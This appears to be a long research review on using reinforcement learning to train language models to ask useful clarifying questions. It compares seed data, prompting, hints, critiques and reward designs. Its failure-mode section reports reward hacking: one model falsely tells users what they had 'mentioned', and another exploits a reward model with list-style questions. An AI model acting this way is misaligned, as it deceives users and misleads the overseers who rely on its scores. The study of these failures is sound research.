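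The reward was a judge model's overall score, yet oddly, the untrained model had the highest average score on both sets. Training seems to have improved accuracy without improving the score it was meant to optimise. Accuracy was also far lower than in the conversations without clarifying questions, where both methods got at least 65% on OpenBookQA and over 90% on SciQA. The questions in these sets are complete, so the model had little to find out by asking. Reward weighting looks sound, but these results are weak evidence that it teaches models to ask useful questions.

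Training on logged conversations can't reinforce a question that isn't in the log. If the model rarely asks questions, someone still has to prompt it for them or write them.

### A recipe for a small seed set

Suppose a policy asks a useful question in response to 0.05% of ambiguous financial requests, which is too rare for direct training. The trainer can spare 300 ambiguous and 300 clear requests that appear in neither the reinforcement learning data nor the test set. The numbers below are reasonable but untested starting points.

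1. **Write the questions.** Show the policy each ambiguous request along with what the user means, and have it write eight questions that would bring this out. Turn to a stronger model only where all eight fail the next two steps.
2. **Remove giveaways.** Drop any question that names the right meaning without a reason visible in the request.
3. **Test what is left.** Let the simulated user reply to each question, hide the user's meaning from the policy again, and have it answer four times. Also have it answer four times without asking. Keep a question only if it leads to more right answers.
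4. **Finish the conversation.** Use one of the policy's own right answers. Save the ordinary prompt with no hint and no instruction to ask, and leave the user's messages out of the loss.
5. **Add the clear requests,** each answered at once, so that the seeds also show when not to ask.
6. **Make the control data.** Copy every conversation, but replace the question with a neutral remark such as "I'm looking at the table now", and have the user volunteer the missing year in the next message. The requests, the facts, the number of turns and the final answers all stay the same.
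7. **Train briefly.** Save the model several times during the first pass. At each point, sample eight rollouts on each of 50 held-out ambiguous requests, at the training temperature. Take the earliest version with a useful-ask rate above 10% and an ask rate below 90%, provided that it still answers clear requests as well as before. Give the control model the same number of steps.
8. **Run the same reinforcement learning** from the seeded model, the control model and the original, with three random seeds each.

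The first three steps take at most about 15,600 short generations, or 52 per ambiguous request. Cook and colleagues' reinforcement learning run had 16,000 rollouts, each a conversation of up to four turns, so producing the seeds should take clearly less compute than the training that follows.

The control in step 6 may teach the model to make small talk and wait for the user to say more. Reinforcement learning with a user simulator that volunteers nothing will soon discourage this habit, but the habit could slow the control model's learning and make the seeded model look better than it should. A second control avoids this problem by keeping the seed conversations unchanged and excluding the questions from the loss. The model still has the questions in its context and learns to use the replies, but it is never trained on writing a question.

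If the control model learns to ask questions as quickly as the seeded one, the trainer can stop writing them for the seed data. Comparing both with the original model shows whether any supervised stage was worth doing.

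## Prompting, hints and novelty rewards

The seed recipe prompts the policy to ask questions, then finetunes it on them before reinforcement learning. A trainer can instead keep the prompt during reinforcement learning, so that the rollouts contain questions and the reward reinforces the useful ones. Other methods add a critique or part of a solution to the context, or change the reward. Almost all the experiments use mathematics, code or software agents, so applying their results to clarifying questions is mostly extrapolation.

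### Why more randomness rarely helps

The simplest way to vary a model's replies is to sample at a higher temperature. Another is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Both affect every token in the reply, including those that were already right.

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of opening its reply with a question. At each later step, it gives a sensible word a probability of 99.9% and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over 10,000 words that make no sense there. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 raises every probability to the power 2/3 and rescales them to sum to 1. The chance of opening with a question rises tenfold, to about 1%. But the chance of a sensible word falls to 82% per step, so only 14% of questions with ten more words are intelligible. The share of replies that open with an intelligible question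 therefore rises from 0.10% to only 0.14%, and practically no 100-word answer is intelligible throughout.

At milder temperatures the text stays readable, but much of the variety makes no difference to the outcome. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), a model operating a phone had to save a note as a .txt file, which meant opening a dropdown menu. With ordinary sampling, the model tapped slightly different points on the file extension but never tapped the menu. The equivalent in the carryforward example would be eight wordings of the same guess.

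*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested several standard remedies for poor exploration on mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each. An entropy bonus made no more of the problems solvable than ordinary training did, and the model's output became steadily more random. Looser clipping, which allows larger updates towards rare successes, had much the same effect.

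They also tried rewarding the model for pass@k instead of single attempts, and it did worse as k increased. Like the single-attempt reward, this objective has nothing to reward when every attempt at a problem fails. When one attempt succeeds, the objective gives some of the credit to the failed attempts to keep the attempts varied, which weakens the signal from the success.

These problems need a long series of correct steps, whereas a clarifying question is short and may be rare only because the model is unlikely to produce its first few words. An entropy bonus might therefore work better for clarifying questions than it did for these problems.

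### Changing the prompt

An instruction can change what the whole reply is about without making its words more random. Suppose a policy asks a clarifying question for 1% of ambiguous requests, and adding "ask before answering" to the prompt raises this to 60%. If all eight rollouts in a group get the instruction, nearly every group will contain at least one clarifying question, compared with 7.7% of groups without it.

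Dilkes and colleagues use a cheaper mix. In each group of eight, five rollouts each get a different instruction and three get the plain prompt. If one of the five is "ask before answering" and the others leave the ask rate at 1%, the chance that a group contains a question is

1 − 0.4 × 0.99⁷ = 63%

In the simple table policy, reinforcement learning then makes questions more likely only for prompts that contain the instruction, because the same request with and without the instruction is stored as two separate entries. Training could raise the ask rate from 60% to 95% with the instruction and leave it at 1% without it. Real users' requests don't include the instruction. A language model uses the same weights for both prompts, so some of the habit will transfer, but it may not be enough.

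Dilkes and colleagues therefore add a second training term. It raises the probability of instructed rollouts that reached a right answer, given the same prompt without the instruction. This is close to finetuning on self-written seeds, except that it runs throughout training and uses fresh rollouts.

The choice of rollouts to copy matters. When Dilkes and colleagues also copied rollouts with wrong answers, accuracy fell 12.9% below ordinary training in a single run. Copying only rollouts with right answers is still too loose a filter for teaching a model to ask clarifying questions. Suppose that with the instruction, the policy asks on 60% of all requests. Suppose also that it is always right on clear requests, whether or not it asks, and that on ambiguous ones it is right 90% of the time after asking and 50% after guessing.

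| Request | Right after asking | Right without asking | Share of copied rollouts that ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 54% | 20% | 73% |
| Clear | 60% | 40% | 60% |

A plain policy that fully matched these proportions would have a selectivity of only 13 points. The trainer can fix this by subtracting 0.1 for each question and copying only rollouts that score above their group's average. On a clear request, a rollout with a needless question then scores 0.9, while an immediate answer scores 1, so the filter removes the rollout with the question.

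In the experiment, the five instructions were general mathematical strategies, such as working backwards or looking for symmetry. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 25.6% on five sets of problems, compared with 24.4% after ordinary training, a relative gain of 5.0%. Without the copying term it averaged 24.8%, and that difference from ordinary training is within the noise. The 4-billion-parameter model did not improve over ordinary training.

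The test mentioned under "From a rate to a training signal" fits this pattern. Before any training, the instructions raised the smaller model's pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4% and lowered the larger model's from 63.3% to 55.8%. The smaller model's single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, so a test with only a few samples per problem would not have shown the benefit. Testing whether instructions make a model ask more questions should take much less compute, because the trainer can count the questions directly. Four hundred conversations are plenty to distinguish a 1% rate of asking from a 60% rate.

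The method needs no extra rollouts, but each training step takes about 1.35 times as much GPU time. The exact instructions seem to matter little, at least in mathematics. Dilkes and colleagues compared every set of five strategies from a list of ten, and the model solved 235 of 250 problems with the best set and 227 with the worst. An instruction to ask questions needs more care. When Li and colleagues' prompt only gave their untrained model the option of asking, it asked more often on clear items than on ambiguous ones.

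A model can also write its own instruction. In strategy-guided exploration, Szot and colleagues have it put a short plan into words before each action. They then encourage variety in the plans in two ways:

- **Mixed temperatures.** The model samples the plan at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and everything after it at about 0.7.
- **Reflection.** In about a quarter of cases, the model sees a plan that failed earlier on the same task and has to write a better one. Less often, in most of the environments, it sees a plan that worked.

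In the temperature example above, raising the temperature for only the first word would make about 1% of replies intelligible questions, seven times as many as raising it for the whole reply. Randomness can similarly be added to the choice of plan. The plans "find out which year the user means" and "give the latest figure" lead to different conversations, and the model can carry out either at a normal temperature.

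On the hard coding problems used in training, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best competing method reached 64% on a single attempt, and strategy-guided exploration reached 73%. The section "Testing whether a strategy was discovered" discusses what it means to exceed the starting model in this way. The advantage carried over to tasks outside the training set:

| Environment | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
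|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Operating a phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household robot, simulated | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Calling software tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The ordinary GRPO models also wrote plans, so planning alone doesn't explain the gains. The gains must come from sampling plans at a higher temperature and from reflection. On a separate set of very hard coding problems, removing either one made the model worse, and failed plans were more useful for reflection than successful ones.

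The method depends on the model's ability to plan. A model with 0.6 billion parameters solved almost nothing with or without it. Even after training, the model has to write a plan before every action, which slows its replies. However, the planning prompt stays the same after training, so the trainer doesn't have to transfer the behaviour to a different prompt. The study didn't test conversations with users, but the method looks fairly easy to adapt to them.

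### Giving away part of the answer

Instructions help only if the model can follow them successfully. On harder problems, a trainer who has a solution can show the model the beginning of it. Qu and colleagues call this privileged on-policy exploration, or POPE:

1. Take a hard problem with a human-written solution.
2. Try openings of different lengths, and find the shortest one from which the model reaches the right answer at least once.
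3. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
4. Train on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems, with a prompt that tells the model to continue from the hint.

The model is never trained to write the hint. The next table gives results without hints on the 256 hard problems used in training.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
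| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| SFT on the human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the hints plus the model's own endings | 5.1% | 24.5% |

(The first row is not zero, even though the model had failed each problem 128 times when the researchers chose them, because even a large sample can miss a rare success.)

Hints made a much larger difference when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. The single-attempt rate on the hard problems fell to 2.2% without hints and was 14.0% with them. Qu and colleagues attribute the fall to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving a model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of the others. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, the easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably if the two were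 unrelated, and helped slightly if they were closely related. Clear requests could similarly slow a model that is learning to ask questions, since they make up 84% of PACIFIC and an immediate answer already earns a reward on many of them.

Practicing with a hint can help a model solve problems without one. Suppose a proof needs a clever substitution followed by ten routine steps. Without a hint, the model gets a reward only if it finds the substitution and completes all ten steps. If the hint gives the substitution, the model can learn the ten steps first. After that, an unhinted rollout that happens on the substitution, or something close to it, will usually succeed, so training can reinforce finding it.

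The unhinted rollouts still have to reach that point. Qu and colleagues think they do so because the model restates the hint in its own words while reasoning, which gives it practice at states it could reach unaided. They tested this by telling the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint. It then solved more of the hinted problems but fewer of the unhinted ones. This supports their explanation fairly well, although the instruction may also have changed the reasoning in other ways.

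A trainer who uses hints for conversation should therefore choose carefully where the hint ends. If it includes the question "Which year do you mean?" and the user's reply, the model practises using the reply but not asking the question. Practice with replies can make asking more worthwhile. If the model gets the right answer 40% of the time after asking but 50% by guessing, training will discourage questions until the model learns to use what the user tells it.

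A hint that stops just before the clarifying question would be better for exploration. It could state that the table has figures for two years and the user has not chosen one. The model then has to write the question itself, and can learn to make the same observation without the hint. This is only a guess from POPE's mathematics results, since POPE has no test with users.

Help can also come from the model's own failures instead of a solution. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger model to score each rollout and write a critique. The policy then gets all the failed attempts in a group, together with their critiques, and writes a second group of improved replies. If the first group's average reward is below 1/8, one successful reply from the second group replaces a failure in the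 first. With eight right-or-wrong rewards, this happens only when all eight attempts fail. The successful reply then has an advantage of 7/8 and the other seven have −1/8, because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The method, called GOLF, also trains the model to write the improved replies. An appendix experiment shows why it combines two kinds of feedback. On 500 mathematics problems that the model had failed four times each, the researchers let it try four more times:

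| What the model sees | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| That its answer was wrong | 0% |
| Its other failed attempts | 18.8% |
| A critique | 27.6% |
| Both | 30.4% |

GOLF is closer to ordinary conversation than the other methods here because one set of its experiments used 7,500 prompts from real chats. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average across six chat and writing scores from 24.3 to 50.2, while a method that used only critiques reached 40.9. The gain over the best alternative was much smaller for Qwen3-8B, which scored 69.3 with GOLF and 67.1 with the alternative. The experiments did not measure whether either model asked more questions.

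Huang and colleagues report that GOLF reached the same performance as ordinary training in less than half as many steps. But each GOLF step generates two groups of replies instead of one, so it generated only about 11% fewer replies in total. The 235-billion-parameter judge also has to write a critique of every attempt.

The replacement reply raises the same transfer problem as an instruction, because the model wrote it with critiques in its context and has to learn to write it without them. GOLF weights each token by u/(u + 0.1), where u is the token's probability without the critiques divided by its probability with them. If "Which" opens 0.1% of replies without the critiques and 60% with them, u is 0.0017, and the token gets about 1.6% of the weight it would have in ordinary imitation. Using u directly would give it only 0.17%. Learning a very rare opening could still be slow at first,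 but on the chat benchmarks this training did much better than simple imitation of the same improved replies.

Critiques can also reveal too much. In GOLF's mathematics training, the feedback includes the correct answer. The equivalent for the carryforward question would be a critique revealing that the user meant 2019. The policy would then "improve" its reply by giving the 2019 figure without asking. A useful critique would reveal only that the reply failed to find out which year the user meant. The judge also has to score whole conversations, because if it scores single replies, it may treat every question the policy asks as a failure to answer.

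### Changing the reward

A trainer can keep solutions out of the model's context and use them only for scoring. In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares each attempt with a human solution hidden from the model and scores it from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–1. An attempt can earn partial credit for a useful idea even if the final answer is wrong. After this first stage, the model is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers.

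The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it had failed 64 times each, and used a copy of the same model as the judge. These are its average single-attempt scores on four sets of competition problems:

| First stage | After the first stage | After ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | Not reported |
| SFT on the human solutions | 4.8% | 24.7% |
| GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards | 44.0% | 48.2% |
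| Self-distillation | 41.8% | 48.8% |
| ExpRL, one score per attempt | 46.4% | 51.9% |
| ExpRL, a score after each step | 46.6% | 51.3% |

In the self-distillation run, the teacher was a copy of the model that could see the solution, and the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. Xiang and colleagues found that these were far from the student's own, which may have made them hard to match. The very poor SFT result agrees with that of Qu and colleagues, whose model also did much worse after SFT on human solutions than after ordinary GRPO. The poor SFT result is weak evidence against seed questions that the policy wrote itself, because the experiment doesn't include any.

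Partial credit can provide a useful signal in a group where no rollout asks a question, which the question bonuses in "Designing a reward that makes questions worthwhile" can't. Suppose all eight rollouts guess, but two of them first note that the table covers two years. If a judge gives those two 0.25 and the rest nothing, each of the two has an advantage of about 1.73 under GRPO. Training then favours noticing the ambiguity, which is a natural first step towards asking. The model could also stop there and learn to write "assuming you mean 2019", so the judge should give more credit for a question than for a stated assumption.

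The version that scores each step can discourage useful opening questions. It rewards a later step by how much it raises the score, but gives the first step its own score minus the final score. Suppose an opening question scores 0.25 and the right answer after the user's reply brings the score to 1. The answer gets an advantage of 0.75, but the question that made it possible gets −0.75. It would be better to score the whole conversation or use a different formula for the first step.

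The method depends heavily on having the right reference solution. Xiang and colleagues measured how often the judge gave a wrong attempt a high score or a right attempt a low one, and averaged the two rates. On mathematics, the average error was 17.8% with the right solution, 39.2% without one and 50.4% with the solution to a different problem. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters had an error near 50% in every case, no better than chance. For clarifying questions, the reference would be a short statement of what the user means, which is much easier to produce than a full solution.

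The judge can be smaller than the policy. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics rose from 15.4% to 31.0%, compared with 24.9% for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. On coding, the model trained with the judge scored 41.9%, below GRPO's 55.0%, probably because running a program already tests it well.

Novelty bonuses need no reference at all. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, reward replies that differ from the others in the same group according to the model's own internal activity. For each reply, they average the model's last-layer activations over all the tokens, which gives a list of numbers h. The reward becomes

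correctness + β × hᵀΣ⁻¹h

Here β sets the size of the bonus, and Σ is the sum of hhᵀ over every reply in the group, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other replies share. If seven replies have identical activations and the eighth points in a completely different direction, the seven get a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth gets about 1.

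The bonus therefore rewards differences in content that random wording might not produce. It adds little computation, because the model computes these activations anyway. But it can only reward replies that the policy has already sampled. If no rollout contains a question, the bonus may go to an unusual guess. Unlike an information-gain bonus, it doesn't depend on whether a user's reply was useful, so it rewards a strange question as much as a good one.

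On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. Ordinary GRPO training reduced the model's success rate over many attempts, and the bonus helped mainly by preventing this. With only a few attempts, the bonus brought little or no gain.

Before adding the bonus to training, Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to select varied answers from a large pool. For most of the stronger models, this found a correct answer sooner than random selection did. For the weakest models, such as one with 0.5 billion parameters, it sometimes took longer. The method also failed on answers sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent text gets a high novelty score without being correct. Tuyls and colleagues leave tasks without a checkable answer to future work.

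Szot and colleagues' results suggest some caution about novelty bonuses in longer tasks. They tried another one, which rewards outputs that a small network can't yet predict, and it did worse than ordinary GRPO in their coding environment.

### Compared with injected examples

| Route | What the trainer has to supply | Where researchers have tried it | Main risk | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
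| Instructions | A few lines of text | Mathematics | The habit stays tied to the instruction or spreads to clear requests | About 35% more GPU time per step |
| Sampled plans | A model that can plan | Code and agents | Slower replies | A plan before every action |
| Hints | A partial solution for each hard problem | Mathematics | The model never practises asking | A search for the right hint |
| Critiques | A strong judge | Chat, mathematics, code | The critique reveals what the user means | A second group of rollouts |
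| Partial credit | A reference for each problem and a competent judge | Mathematics, science, code | The model learns to please the judge | At least one judge call per rollout |
| Novelty bonus | Access to the model's activations | Mathematics | Strange replies that help nobody | Little |
| Injected examples | Checked conversations with good questions | Dialogue, including Q-priming | The model copies flaws or hidden knowledge | Writing the examples and a round of SFT |

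Injected examples have the best evidence for teaching a model to ask questions, because Cook and colleagues directly measured their effect on the ask rate. An instruction takes much less work, though, and the trainer can test in an afternoon whether it is worth pursuing. The test needs about 50 ambiguous and 50 clear requests, each used in eight conversations with the instruction and eight without.

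If the instruction makes the model ask useful questions on more than about 10% of ambiguous requests, a sensible first attempt is to train with the instruction and teach the model to give the successful responses to the plain prompt. If the model asks often but about the wrong things, a critique or a hint that stops before the question would help more than a stronger instruction. If it rarely asks even when told to, instructions will produce few successes for reinforcement learning to reinforce, and the trainer should inject examples.

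The first case overlaps with the seed recipe, since both train the plain policy on questions it wrote with help. The seed recipe does this once, so someone can read all the examples before the model trains on them. Copying during training uses questions from a policy that keeps improving, but nobody checks them by hand. None of these studies compared the two on the same task. Until someone does, I would use the seed recipe for a small project, mainly because its mistakes are easier to find.

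## How question asking goes wrong during training

Reinforcement learning can make a model stop asking useful questions, ask empty ones, ignore the replies or ask too often. The average reward does not reliably reveal these problems because it can stay high or rise while they develop.

### Questions disappear

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping experiment shows how training can make a model stop asking questions. A customer says something like "What size is that jacket?", and the model sees a list of the items this could mean, with their brands, prices and positions in the shop. At each turn, the model either asks about one attribute or ends the conversation by naming an item. It earns 1 for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question, with at most three questions allowed. A scripted customer always replies truthfully.

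Of the 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one, 184 need two and 48 need three or more. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 51.9% of the clear conversations but in only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Its average reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it earned when told to answer immediately.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then finetuned the model to imitate an oracle, a program that asks about the attribute that best splits the remaining items and answers when only one is left. The imitator asked on every ambiguous request and on no clear one. Three kinds of reinforcement learning started from this model:

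- GRPO, with groups of four rollouts.
- ArCHer, which adds a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow each message. In this experiment, the critic also chose between asking and answering.
- BACE, which freezes the finetuned model and trains only a small network to make that choice.

The last two columns show how often each method asked the right number of questions and then named the right item.

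| Method | Average reward | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle imitation | 0.938 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

One bad run explains most of GRPO's shortfall. It earned 0.881, while the other four averaged about 0.937. After about 8,000 training conversations, it stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the conversations that needed more. In contrast, all five ArCHer runs tended to stop one question short in the harder conversations.

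GRPO may be even less stable than the table suggests. On a separate set of 960 conversations, the reported averages are possible only if one of the five runs never asked a question. But all five runs asked questions on the main test set, supposedly at the same point in training.

### Why the second question goes first

Because GRPO gives a whole rollout one advantage, a redundant question in a successful rollout gets as much credit as a useful one.

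Dividing by the standard deviation may also weaken the incentive to ask a second question. Suppose two items remain after the first question. Asking again guarantees a right answer and a total reward of 0.8, while guessing earns 0.9 or −1.1 with equal chances. If one rollout in a group of four guesses and the others ask, a lucky guess has an advantage of +1.73 and an unlucky one −1.73. These cancel on average, even though guessing lowers the expected reward by 0.9. Without the division, the advantages are +0.075 and −1.425, so training clearly discourages guessing. Khebour and Krishnaswamy did not test this explanation. It would also fit the fact that models keep asking the first question, since ambiguous requests typically match about four items and an immediate guess is usually wrong.

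The model also had little practice with second questions during reinforcement learning. Fewer than 10% of the training conversations needed more than one question. GRPO updated the weights only 38 to 66 times in the whole run, probably because the rewards within most groups of four were equal.

BACE keeps the model that writes the questions frozen. At each turn, this model writes one question and one answer, and a chooser estimates how much reward each would bring. The chooser also receives information about which items the replies have not ruled out. All five runs ended with almost the same reward and made the same decisions in all but two test conversations. More than 99% of those decisions follow the simple rule of asking while more than one item is left.

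Someone could program that rule by hand here, because the model gets a list of the possible items, and the list has only one item when the request is clear. BACE's result is therefore decent evidence for training the decision to ask separately from the wording, but it provides little evidence about conversations where nobody has listed the possible meanings. Some shorter BACE runs were also unstable. In one, the estimated values of asking and answering became close, and the share of ambiguous points where the model asked went from 95% to 0%, 21%, 84% and back to 0% at successive checks.

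Another remedy is to credit each turn separately. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) score each turn by the simulated user's next reaction. A turn scores +1 if the user confirms something or supplies requested information, −1 if the user objects or asks for clarification, and 0 if the reply is vague. They compare these scores across rollouts at the same turn and add the result to the ordinary advantage. Across nine sets of customer service tasks, average success rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one, with the largest gains on telecom tasks.

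This method counts supplying requested information as progress even if the information is useless, so the model could learn to ask easy questions. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight of the reaction score to reduce this risk.

Questions can also disappear when the reward doesn't depend on them. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer service model with a reward based only on the final state of a database. When they hid the user's "yes", the model asked for confirmation again 74% of the time before training, but went ahead without confirmation 78% of the time after training. Per-turn credit wouldn't fix this unless some part of the reward covered confirmation. By contrast, the primed model in Cook and colleagues' experiment kept asking questions even though the reward was only for right answers.

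### When imitating an oracle is safe

Oracle imitation worked well in the shopping test because the model could infer everything the oracle's decisions depended on. The oracle knows which item the customer means, but it uses only the list and the replies so far to choose its questions and decide when to stop.

An expert who relies on information the model won't have is a bad example for it to copy, as the invented user details in STaR-GATE showed. For instance, an expert who already knows that the user means 2019 has no reason to ask about the year. A trainer can check for this problem by giving the expert only what the model will see and testing whether the expert still makes the same choice.

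SFT also doesn't account for how much each mistake matters, because it treats a needless question and a wrong answer alike, as departures from the example. If the penalty for a question rose from 0.1 to 1.2, guessing between two items would earn 0 on average and asking would earn −0.2, but a model trained to imitate examples of asking would keep asking until someone rewrote them.

The model trained by imitation needed far fewer examples to learn when to ask than to get multi-question conversations right. With only 150 training conversations, it could separate ambiguous requests from clear ones almost perfectly, but its accuracy in conversations that needed several questions was 33%. That accuracy rose to 71% with all 11,035 usable real conversations and to 88% with another 18,600 synthetic ones.

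### Questions become empty or false

A model can keep asking questions without learning anything from them. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO to find out how people like things explained. The model could ask five questions about things like tone or the use of analogies. GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer based on what the model had learned, and the reward measured how well the answer matched the user's hidden preferences.

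In one version, a cooperative simulated user added a sentence or two to each reply. The trained model began its questions with false claims about what the user had said, such as "You also mentioned you prefer auditory repetition". The simulated user replied that it wasn't sure and that the model should do whatever it thought best, without objecting to the claims. In the conversation that Bose and colleagues print, all five questions contain such a claim, and four of the replies provide no useful information.

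The reward depended only on the final answer, so a false claim about what the user had said earlier carried no penalty if the simulator accepted it. A judge model can detect such claims by checking each one against the transcript, which is much easier than judging whether a question is useful. The trainer can then penalise false claims and instruct the simulator to correct them.

A second model can also supervise the simulator. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of coding agents with simulated clients, a supervisor checks each client reply for accuracy, completeness and scope before the agent sees it. This needs at least one extra model call per reply, and the supervisor would need separate instructions to catch false claims in the agent's questions.

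For their main experiments, Bose and colleagues used a passive user who answered briefly and volunteered nothing. The trained model then asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions. To measure this, the researchers compared pairs of users who had answered the same question differently. The model's next question never differed on competition mathematics, and it differed in 21% to 28% of cases on three other sets of problems.

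The problem was not visible from the model's score alone. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, the model scored 76 on mathematics, its best result. A baseline that asked no questions and assumed average preferences scored 74 on mathematics and beat the trained model on the other three sets. Comparing a trained model with such a baseline takes little effort and is worth doing early.

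Bose and colleagues' own method learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together, then updates its prediction of the user's preferences after each reply. It scored 77 to 87 and changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases. Choosing questions at random scored almost as well, so the benefit came mostly from interpreting the replies better. The method needs complete profiles from many users, which a trainer may not have.

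Models can also exploit a reward based on how they word questions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained with a simulated patient learned to put several questions in one message and to present them as lists of options, because the reward model wrongly gave such messages high scores. The researchers add penalties for such tricks as they discover them during training.

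Models can also overfit to one user simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares training with a simulated user at temperature 0.1 and at 1.0. The low-temperature run earned higher rewards in training, but its model got worse over time when GPT-4.1 played the user, while the model from the high-temperature run held steady or improved. Testing with a second simulator during training would reveal the problem, and a more varied simulator helps prevent it.

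### The model doesn't use the replies

A good question doesn't help if the model ignores or misreads the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) finetuned two models on PACIFIC's financial conversations, without reinforcement learning. The next table shows how often the models asked on ambiguous requests, and how often their final answers were right when they had correctly chosen between asking and answering.

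| Model | Asks before SFT | Asks after SFT | Right after asking | Right on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 68% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 71% | 18% | 36% |

Su and Healey seem to overstate slightly when they conclude that the main bottleneck is answering correctly after the user replies. The models also got most of the clear requests wrong, which means much of the difficulty is in the financial questions themselves. Accuracy after asking was lower still, by 10 points for Llama and 18 points for Qwen. Some of that gap comes from bad clarifying questions, because the simulated user replied "irrelevant" to any question that didn't match the expected one.

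Overall accuracy barely changed when Su and Healey added synthetic conversation turns and varied the share with clarifying questions from 10% to 90%. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, human answers to models' clarifying questions also did not make the models more accurate.

The final score doesn't show whether the simulated user gave a bad reply or the model ignored a good one. In PersonaCUABench, Li and colleagues looked at information tasks where an agent had asked about a requirement that the user left out. The agents then met the requirement in only 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% of the time when the original request stated the same requirements. But 9% of the simulated users' replies contradicted the task. When one agent asked which year the user meant, the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website only had data for 2024.

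To separate these causes, a trainer can run the same tasks in three ways:

1. The simulator replies to the model's question as usual.
2. A person writes a correct reply to the question.
3. The opening request includes the missing fact.

If the second way works better than the first, the problem is in the simulator. If the third works better than the second, the model is probably asking the wrong question or failing to use the reply, and reading a few dozen conversations should show which. Kong and colleagues' information-gain score is an easier way to check for ignored replies, because a score near zero means the reply hardly affected the model's next message.

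Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train on a measure that takes the use of replies into account:

value of a question = average reward after asking it − average reward if the model carries on by itself

Both averages come from running the current model from the same point in the conversation. The model can still ask its own questions as it continues, so the difference measures what this question adds. The difference can be negative while the model misuses replies and become positive once it learns to use them.

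The paired rollouts train a small controller to predict which questions are worthwhile, and they train the policy to ask such questions and act on the replies. With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings, by up to 13.2 points on travel planning. Freezing the controller while the policy trained lowered the average score in all six settings where Huang and colleagues tried it, which fits the idea that a question's value changes as the model learns. The method also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. It mainly requires an environment that can restart a conversation from the same point several times.

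### Users who leave things out

Cooperative simulated users say more than many real people do, so training with less forthcoming ones seems an obvious remedy. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing sentences in the user's replies with "[inaudible]", each with a probability of 20% or 40%. The simulator still knew everything and believed it had said everything. These are the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter model on retail service and travel booking tasks:

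| Trained with | Retail, full replies | Retail, 40% hidden | Booking, full replies | Booking, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% hidden | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training with hidden sentences did not make the model better at handling them. Neither mixing the two kinds of user nor hiding more sentences as training went on improved results by more than the variation between runs. Three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points.

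Too few questions was not the problem, since a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the model ask five times as often after a hidden sentence but hardly changed its success rate. Bao and colleagues also copied 150 conversations at points where important information seemed to be lost and continued them in several ways. Restoring the full reply raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat themselves recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every hidden sentence recovered only 12%. When they checked their labels, they found that some of the conversations had lost no booking detail. In the 105 correctly labelled ones, a single request recovered 25%.

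Telling the model which booking fields were missing recovered 14%. A bonus for recovering lost information also did not change behaviour. Even the broader of two bonuses gave a different signal from the task reward in fewer than 7% of groups.

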